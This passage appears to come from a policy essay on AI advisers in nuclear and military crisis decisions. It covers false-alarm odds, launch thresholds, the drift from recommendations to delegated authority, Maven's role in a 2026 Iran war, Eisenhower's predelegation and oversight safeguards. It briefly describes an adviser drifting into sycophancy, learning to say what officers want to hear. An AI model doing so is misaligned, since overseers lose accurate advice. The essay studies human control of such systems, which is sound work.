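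Other alarms ended through routine checks. In the Oregon case, only one of three West Coast radars reported the missile, but it did so "with high confidence" (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). In March 1980, officers tracked a real Soviet launch whose possible path included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. They ended their emergency call after five minutes, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). These cases suggest that a reading from a second, independent machine is much more reassuring than high confidence from a single machine.

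Such stories don't show that doubt is always right. The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear missiles, so anyone who doubted a warning of such an attack was correct. An AI that called every alarm false would also have been right every time, but it would fail if an attack were real.

The chance that an alarm is real depends partly on the political situation. Suppose that the sensors would detect any real attack and that a serious false alarm occurs on one day in 100. (There were at least four between October 1979 and June 1980, so this rate is plausible for that period.) If a real attack occurs on one day in 100,000 in peacetime, an alarm is 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. In a grave crisis, the daily chance of an attack might rise to one in 50. An alarm would then be twice as likely to be real as false, and an officer who dismissed it would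 probably be wrong.

An AI adviser would have to detect this change with few past examples to learn from. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use of AI in nuclear decisions. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones.

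### How AI could give leaders more time, or less

AI could give leaders more time by speeding up the assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. If such tools cut the assessment in the table from eight minutes to four, the president would have 13 minutes instead of nine.

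Horowitz thinks the extra minutes could allow slower and more careful reasoning. But leaders benefit only if they trust the faster warning enough to use it. Horowitz expects militaries to trust new AI too much at first and then, after accidents, too little. Once trust has fallen, officers might use the four minutes they had saved to check the machine. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means, since a machine may lack the political context.

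AI may speed up a crisis that would otherwise last for days more than one in which missiles are already in flight, because it does not make existing missiles fly faster. Horowitz describes a conventional war in which both sides use AI to find targets and coordinate attacks. Each side could fear losing so quickly that its leader would have no time for a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear gives governments a reason to plan to launch on warning of an attack, or to give commanders permission in advance to launch.

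AI can also produce more information than a leader can absorb. If A's systems generate 40 warnings an hour and each takes two minutes to read, the leader needs 80 minutes to read an hour's warnings. An adviser that summarised them would help, but the leader would then depend on its choice of what to leave out. Overloaded people may also rely on a machine too much.

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that such a flood of information could be dangerous even if the information were accurate and humans stayed in charge (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*). In their example, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move and recommends nothing, but a worried official could still read the movement as preparation for an attack.

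They support the argument with an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans considered a winnable ground war with Iran. Each participant could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent because the deadlier strike made the smaller one look moderate.

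The participants had no deadline and were not leaders, so the experiment is evidence of how people respond to a list of options, not how time pressure affects them. But a leader in a hurry has less time to ask what is missing from the list. An AI that drafts the options could therefore influence the decision before it recommends anything, and a conflict-averse one could steer it towards restraint.

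Scharre and Depp are less worried about nuclear AI, at least for now. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), published in June, they write that putting AI into American nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is reassuring about the risk of machines launching missiles, but less so about the danger Slovic and Lin describe, which requires only that AI shape the information that reaches leaders.

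During the 2026 war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report. According to CNN's sources, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and halted the operation (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officials might not have time for such a check if they were responding to a missile rather than a slow-moving cargo ship.

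These views are easier to connect if, as Horowitz argues, governments take fewer risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike capability (their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may find automation more tempting than less vulnerable powers do, but accepts that there is too little evidence to test this yet. If he is right, the same flood of warnings would be much more dangerous for a government that feared losing its weapons, because it might lose them if it waited to see what happened.

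### Whether advice to wait is different

Advice to wait has an advantage over most other advice, because a leader can usually still change course after waiting but not after launching an attack. Waiting therefore seems to leave the final decision to a human, even if the leader has had no time to question the adviser, as long as the leader still has forces to command and a way to reach them.

Suppose A's sensors report a nuclear attack by B. A's leader counts a launch on a false alarm as a loss of 100, because it would start a nuclear war that nobody intended. If the attack is real, waiting causes an extra loss, *w*, compared with launching immediately. With *q* as the chance that the attack is real, launching is better only if

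*qw* > 100(1 − *q*), or *q* > 100/(100 + *w*).

If A has submarines that B cannot find and communications that would survive an attack, A might lose only some missile silos by waiting, so *w* might be 2. The leader should then wait unless the chance of a real attack is above 98 per cent. If A's weapons are all in a few places that B could destroy, *w* might be 60, and the leader should launch if that chance is above about 63 per cent.

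In the grave crisis described earlier, an alarm had about a 67 per cent chance of being real. At those odds, the leader with secure forces should wait and the leader with vulnerable forces should launch, even though both have the same information and are equally averse to starting a war by mistake. In peacetime, when nearly every alarm is false, both should wait.

Secure weapons are of little use if the leader cannot send them orders. Chambers and colleagues treat losing contact with the forces as a possible source of time pressure in a large attack. If A's submarines would survive but there is a 30 per cent chance of losing communications, the average loss from waiting is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 2 = 19.4, and the threshold falls from 98 to 84 per cent.

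Now add a conflict-averse adviser that counts the harm of a mistaken launch as 200 instead of 100.

| A's situation | Cost of waiting if the attack is real | A's leader should launch above | The adviser recommends launching above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces and communications secure | 2 | 98 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Forces secure, communications may fail | 19.4 | 84 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Forces vulnerable | 60 | 63 per cent | 77 per cent |

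The adviser's aversion to conflict hardly matters when forces and communications are secure, because the leader should almost always wait anyway. It matters most when they are vulnerable. In that case, at a 67 per cent chance of attack, the leader would launch but the adviser would recommend waiting. If the attack were real, following that advice could leave the leader unable to make any further decisions.

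The values in the table are only illustrative. Some leaders might see no point in retaliating once deterrence had failed, so they would set *w* near zero and always wait. They would be unwise to admit it, since an opponent who believed them would have less reason to fear retaliation. A vulnerable state that always waits also gives its opponent more to gain by striking first, which is one of the conditions Fearon thought could make peace harder to keep.

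Delay can do harm even when nobody threatens the state's weapons. In the regional war that Chambers and colleagues describe, the opponent may use a few nuclear weapons because it expects the other side to respond too slowly. An adviser known to recommend waiting in every crisis would encourage that expectation. Delay also helped B in the frontier dispute, where it used two weeks of talks to fortify its positions.

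A useful recommendation to wait would therefore include a reason and a limit. If the adviser says "Wait four minutes for the second radar, because we lose nothing before minute 23," an officer on the call can confirm or dispute that in seconds. Without a reason and a limit, the leader learns only that the adviser leans toward waiting. An AI could also easily repeat such a bare recommendation at every deadline, until the state had in effect chosen not to respond.

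Discovering a fault in the adviser could itself add pressure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a government which finds that someone has compromised its AI may start to doubt that its critical forces would survive. If conflict already looks imminent, those doubts could push leaders to escalate deliberately. A's leader might have been willing to wait because the AI said the submarines were safe, but could lose that confidence just when conflict seems close.

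### More time or a more restrained adviser

A sceptic of the proposal might say that governments should make decisions less urgent instead of arguing about an adviser's leaning. The figures above support this for a reported missile attack. Securing a vulnerable state's forces and communications raises the threshold for launching from 63 to 98 per cent, while the conflict-averse adviser raises it only to 77. To match secure forces, the adviser would have to count the harm of a mistaken launch 30 times over, which few governments would accept.

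Chambers and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the pressure, including earlier warning, more survivable forces, better communications and conventional weapons that could replace a nuclear strike in some cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes another proposal, "decide under attack". While the incoming missiles were still in flight, the president would decide to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set time to strike. That could leave time to discover a false alarm, as long as an order to cancel could still get through.

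Having nuclear forces that can survive an attack does not by itself give a president more time to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that most deployed American nuclear weapons are on submarines that a missile attack could not destroy, and argues that the United States therefore no longer needs to launch its land-based missiles quickly to deter an attack. A critic in the Carter administration had already written that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The United States still has the option of launching under attack. Chambers and colleagues agree that American forces are highly survivable but recommend keeping the ability to use nuclear weapons quickly, because giving it up would remove an option in extreme circumstances and show adversaries that it was gone.

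Even an adviser with no leaning can be useful here. A president who hears that missiles will land in 20 minutes may feel that waiting means losing everything. If most of the submarines would survive, an accurate adviser could say so and explain how little the president would lose by waiting.

States with vulnerable forces are in a harder position. Submarines take years to build and many governments cannot afford enough of them, while an AI adviser might be available within months. But mistaken advice to wait could also do these states the most harm. Advances in AI could make more states vulnerable if drones and sensors made it easier to find mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that finding them will be easy, because launchers move while an attacker prepares to strike and tracking submarines in real time is difficult. Still, a leader who wrongly believes that the submarines are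 exposed will feel the same pressure to launch as a leader whose submarines are exposed.

The outcome of a longer crisis depends less on whether weapons can survive the next half-hour. In 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington could take many hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed on a direct link the following year. Faster communication lets a leader ask whether an alarming move was an accident, and lets the opponent explain or reverse it. It also gives an adviser that is good at finding settlements more opportunities to suggest one. In a longer crisis, humans would have time to judge the adviser's proposals, and the quality of those proposals could matter at least as much as the state's missiles.

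## How advice turns into delegated authority

The sixth premise is that the arrangement would last. A leader might question every recommendation in an adviser's first month but approve most of them unread by its third year, even though no one decided to give the adviser more power. Most of the evidence on this comes from military targeting, where AI advice is already routine, so it applies only indirectly to decisions to threaten or start a war.

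### From filtering reports to acting alone

Suppose A uses its conflict-averse adviser to handle daily incidents along the border with B, such as a patrol that strays over the line or a radar that locks on to an aircraft. The adviser could take over these decisions in five steps.

| Step | What the adviser does | What A's officers still decide | Sign that the step has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
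| Filtering | Picks 200 of the day's 5,000 reports as needing a response | How to respond to those 200 | Officers no longer open the other reports |
| Ranking | Lists possible responses, best first | Which response to choose, including one not on the list | Officers almost never go outside the list |
| Default | Drafts the order for its first choice | Whether to depart from the draft | Approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written reason |
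| Routine approval | Sends drafts faster than anyone can study them | Formally everything, in practice a few odd cases | Approvals take seconds, and planted errors get through |
| Advance permission | Acts by itself in listed cases | What is on the list, and when to cancel it | A signed rule, or actions with no approval on record |

Only the last step delegates authority, because in the earlier steps a person still decides each case, even if carelessly. A rule that lets the adviser act unless an officer objects within 30 seconds also delegates authority, because the adviser can act without an officer deciding that it should.

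Routine approval is the hardest step to detect. Officers who approve 98 per cent of recommendations may have stopped scrutinising them, or the recommendations may be very good. The ministry can find out by including a few plainly wrong recommendations and checking whether officers reject them. It can also test whether officers are following the order of the list by moving the second-best response to the top for a week and seeing if they choose it as often as they used to choose the best one.

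In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a military example of ranking. Analysts ask a system for targets and get a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. One analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target is about to move, the system offers a revised plan with a bigger bomb, and officers weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. Humans make each choice, but every option the system offers is a way to strike.

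*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), from the US National Defense University, presents a model with five levels of AI autonomy. At the first level, AI gathers data and makes recommendations. At the second, it prioritises options, and at the third, it carries out limited tasks under supervision. At the fourth, it selects and executes actions within a defined mission. At the fifth, it directs itself in complex surroundings under a strategy that humans set beforehand. Annett and Giordano think that from the second level, the way options are framed starts to shape what people see before they deliberate. They also argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because AI is allowed to do more.

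That argument is sound, but it shows a limit of Annett and Giordano's levels, which mostly describe what the machine is allowed to do. An adviser whose recommendations officers study and one whose recommendations they approve unread could both be classed as level two. Nobody has tested the model's categories in an experiment. Its advice for a crisis is also ambiguous, because Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high but would allow more autonomy when time is short, and both are true in a nuclear crisis.

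### The gap in Directive 3000.09

American policy focuses on the last step, the use of force. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame a mistaken presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it does not itself use force. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because these systems can also weaken the human's part in a decision.

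An American version of A's adviser could therefore pass through the first four steps without the directive applying, and the directive would probably not apply at the fifth unless the adviser controlled a weapon. Standing permission to pull back a patrol or offer B a concession involves no use of force, but an opponent could exploit it. This kind of permission may also be the easiest to get, because automatic restraint sounds harmless.

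Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous" has no agreed meaning, even for weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, a careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, readable records of the system's reasoning, and legal reviews.

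### Why officers stop checking

Careful review takes a lot of time. If A's adviser makes 200 recommendations a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the total is about 33 hours, more than four officers can do in eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, the total is a little over three hours, which one officer can do in less than half a shift. Checking each recommendation at three separate stages, for ten minutes each time, would take 100 hours.

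A large military could pay for enough people to review every target. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift each. A proper check could take far longer and need several specialists, but a large number of targets leads to hasty approval only if nobody hires the reviewers. According to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026), the team for reducing civilian harm at US Central Command, which runs the war, was instead cut from ten people to one.

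A state has only one head of government, who cannot review every recommendation, and hiring more staff does not change that. Somebody has to choose which recommendations the leader sees. If the AI adviser makes that choice too, it is filtering recommendations even at the top of the government.

Rivals add to the pressure. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that once one side has automated its forces, its adversary may have to do the same. If B answers each border incident in a minute and A takes ten, A will often be responding to a situation that has already changed. According to a critical article in War on the Rocks (2026), militaries under such pressure increasingly treat human judgement as the bottleneck to remove.

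Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. An officer who used to assess 50 incidents a week might assess only two without help once the adviser is in use. Ten years later, most of the people who remember working without it will have left, and switching it off will look reckless.

Fear of blame can also lead officers to defer to the adviser. Suppose a self-protective officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the adviser is wrong about an incident. Overriding it by mistake would bring 10 units of blame, because the right answer was on the screen. Approving a bad recommendation would bring only 2, because any colleague would have done the same. The expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overriding and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for approving, so the officer approves a recommendation that is probably wrong. With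 these figures, the officer would override the adviser only when more than 83 per cent sure that it was wrong.

A fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine shows how these pressures might combine. An officer doubts an AI's warning, a newly arrived colleague remarks that the system was almost always right in training, and another AI fills the officer's screen with strike orders she never asked for. Each part of the story is an ordinary design choice or something a colleague could easily say.

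### Maven in the war with Iran

The best real example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to filter drone footage for possible militant hideouts. By 2026, Maven had become something close to a default. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could use it to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and generate plans that specified the route of attack and the munitions. A Pentagon official told a Palantir conference that users could now go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system".

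Reports differ on what Anthropic's Claude contributed. Klare writes that the Pentagon combined it with Maven in late 2024 to improve targeting options. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the total at 13,500 and says Maven provided some support for almost all of the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had helped cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).

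It is unclear whether Maven's users had reached the point of routine approval. Officials said that human officers reviewed every target, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that their time to do so was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Former military officials described a slower process for fixed sites (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The United States had compiled its list of these sites over decades, military lawyers could examine it, and reviewers normally rechecked each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI mostly helped with moving or previously unknown targets.

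The Pentagon has not published how long officers spent on each target or what share they rejected, two figures that would largely settle the matter. The public evidence therefore shows that human approval became faster, but not that anyone gave Maven permission to strike. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September thought that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They may be right, but a legislature would need a different remedy for careless approval than for machines acting without authorisation.

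The same question remains open about the worst known mistake of the war, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts who missed changes in satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not released its own findings.

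CNN's account, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, matters most for a conflict-averse adviser. Three sources told CNN that the target-development software had repeatedly warned its users to recheck old intelligence, and that the users ignored the warnings for "expediency". If that is correct, the software gave the more cautious advice and the people in charge were in too much of a hurry to take it. An adviser that urged restraint in the middle of a war could easily be ignored for the same reason.

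Central Command responded by having the software do more of the checking. Dozens of changes to Maven now let it reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. These changes might well have saved the school, but they also give officers another reason to assume that a person or the software has already checked a target.

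The clearest delegation around this war was from senior people to junior ones. Current and former officials told Allam (2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*) that the Trump administration lowered the rank at which officers can authorise lethal force. The Pentagon may soon delegate more to machines. In early October, Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan is evidence that the Pentagon wants more autonomous warfare, but it doesn't yet show what machines will be allowed to do without human approval.

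### Eisenhower's advance permission

President Eisenhower made a much graver delegation in the 1950s, without AI, when he gave senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to ask him or no way to reach him. This was deliberate from the start. A 1956 policy paper in *The President and the Bomb*, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, left it to the president to determine any authorisation "given in advance".

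The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes how the permission grew in stages. In late 1956 the permission covered air defence against bombers over American territory. Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions to the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, and to the commander of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles.

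Eisenhower tightened the wording of his predelegation instructions over many months so that nobody could assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He said in 1958 that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". A 1957 draft limited any use to the necessary number and size of weapons and required an immediate report to the president (The President and the Bomb, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*). The instructions for Strategic Air Command refer to a nuclear attack on the United States that had "in fact occurred", confirmed through procedures the president had approved (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The permission lasted only until the commander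 could reach the president or a successor.

Even so, the final version was very broad. In about three years, permission to shoot down bombers had expanded into permission to use nuclear weapons first. Burr writes that if Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

The delegated authority was also hard to take back. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded by January 1963 that they were not in the country's interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. Yet in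 March 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version, and President Johnson approved it. The Archive found it "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

Unlike Maven's case, Eisenhower's began with a deliberate delegation of authority, which officials drafted, argued over and signed, rather than with people approving recommendations too quickly. Their successors then let it continue because they found it easier to keep the permission than to cancel it. The commanders were also human, so any of them could have hesitated, whereas an automated system would hesitate only if its designers had planned for it.

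### Whether institutions can refuse

The best argument for the sixth premise is that a government can decline to sign if the last step needs a signature. Most of the large nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of launches, and even the Soviet Perimeter system needed people to activate it. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to take humans out of targeting altogether. Naval defences such as Phalanx and Aegis, which can engage incoming threats under preset conditions without a human decision on each shot, have been in service for decades without leading governments to automate decisions about war.

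Decisions to threaten or fight are also rare. A leader who faces one ultimatum a month has time to study the adviser's case and is under far less pressure than a border command that receives 200 recommendations a day. The sixth premise is therefore much stronger for a head of government than for lower-ranking officers, although a border incident can start a war.

However, Eisenhower's instructions weaken the argument from nuclear launch rules. The arrangement was so secret that references to it appeared in print only in the early 1980s, and the Pentagon took nearly two more decades to release details. Whether some form of it still exists is unknown. A public promise of human control shows that a government dislikes admitting to delegation, but not necessarily that it has refused to do so.

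Refusing to delegate authority also works only when someone asks for approval, and no one asks a minister whether officers may stop opening the raw reports. An article in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, argues that people trying to keep pace with such systems will at best maintain an illusion of control while the machines control events in practice. The evidence from Iran does not show this much, but a ban on delegated authority would not prevent such a loss of control.

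### What would happen to a conflict-averse adviser

Drift could leave the adviser in charge. Suppose A's officers treat each of the 200 daily incidents as a small version of the earlier bargain with B. One officer can study 48 of them at ten minutes each. The officer overrules the adviser whenever they disagree on those cases and approves its advice on the other 152 without reading them. The deference rate is 0.76, well above the 0.56 at which B starts to gain from low offers. With a second officer, A can study 96 incidents, the rate falls to 0.52, and B does better by offering what the officers would have accepted on their own.

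So A's bargaining position could depend on whether it employs one more officer. The example assumes officers pick incidents at random. If they could tell in advance which ones mattered, a single officer might be enough. But B would find this deference rate easier to learn than a leader's, because it sees how A responds to 200 incidents every day.

A might instead replace the adviser with a more forceful one. Before giving a system authority, a ministry would want to see a good record. Suppose officers override the conflict-averse adviser 40 times in 200 and a more hawkish system only 4 times in 200. The hawkish system would look more reliable, though the figures measure only how often each system agrees with the officers. Replacing a model need not take long. Klare reports that after barring Anthropic, the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role, and a ministry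 that thought its adviser too peaceful could do the same.

The ministry might also keep the adviser and retune it, perhaps by deleting the instructions that made it restrained. This could even happen by accident. If engineers train each new version on the recommendations that officers accepted, the adviser will learn to predict what officers want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this tendency, known as sycophancy, among the faults that researchers have already observed in leading models. The adviser would become a little less restrained with each update, and officers would mistake the change for improvement.

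A conflict-averse adviser seems more likely to be replaced or retuned than to be given power over decisions to use force, because the officers who would have to grant that power are the ones it disagrees with. It could well end up making the decisions about small concessions, which no weapons policy covers.

### What each safeguard would catch

Written limits make misuse of an existing permission easier to detect. If A's rule lets the adviser pull patrols back by up to two kilometres, a five-kilometre withdrawal is an obvious breach. Limits don't help in the first four steps, when no permission has been given, and the permission Eisenhower gave grew even though he edited its limits himself. An expiry date would force a new decision, although in 1964 the decision was to carry on.

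Requiring a second human's consent would guard against one person's rashness, but it does less against automation bias. If two officers each miss 90 per cent of planted errors, and they miss errors independently, 81 per cent still get past both. If both rely on the same screen for the same reasons, the figure stays near 90 per cent. The second person would be more useful working from the raw reports.

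Records of overrides are the best way to detect routine approval, especially when combined with planted errors. Annett and Giordano recommend logs that outsiders can audit and compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told Newsweek that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. Records could also reduce the fear of blame if they showed that officers who overrode the adviser were often right. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2025) proposes mandatory override mechanisms, but these won't catch errors if officers are afraid to use them.

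A minimum decision time is easy to enforce but weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. At A's border command, five seconds for each of 200 daily recommendations would total about 17 minutes. That would stop officers from approving a whole page with one click, but it would not give them enough time to read what they were approving.

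Exercises without the adviser would reveal lost skills, which cannot be seen in any log. A could switch the adviser off for one day a month. If officers who normally handle 200 incidents manage only 60, the ministry will have learned in peacetime that it can no longer do without the adviser. These exercises would not reveal which way the adviser's recommendations lean.

Fail-safe reviews are broader, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. It calls for all nuclear states to include AI in these reviews, because keeping a human in the loop may offer little protection if that person depends on AI assessments to keep up. An outside team could compare current practice with practice at the last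 review and notice a gradual change that insiders no longer saw. But routine approval is neither accidental nor unauthorised, so a review may not catch it, and one limited to nuclear systems might never examine an AI adviser that handles border patrols.

Commanders will not welcome all safeguards for an automated force equally. Torges sorts these safeguards into three groups. The first makes sure that the force obeys only genuine orders, and the second limits the damage that one hacked or faulty part can do. Commanders have good reason to want both, because both protect their own control. The third group checks whether the orders from the top are sound, for example by requiring a second person's agreement or by letting subordinates refuse an unlawful command. Commanders often resist these checks, which usually can't be introduced without their agreement.

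A second human's consent is in that last group. A public record of overrides would feel much the same to the person whose decisions it exposed, and so would the conflict-averse adviser itself, since its purpose is to make a leader reconsider an order to fight. A government that wanted both the adviser and the checks would do best to adopt them together and early. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that military programmes gain supporters and users come to depend on them, which makes later limits harder to impose. Maven became a permanent Pentagon programme in March 2026, less than a month into the war with Iran.
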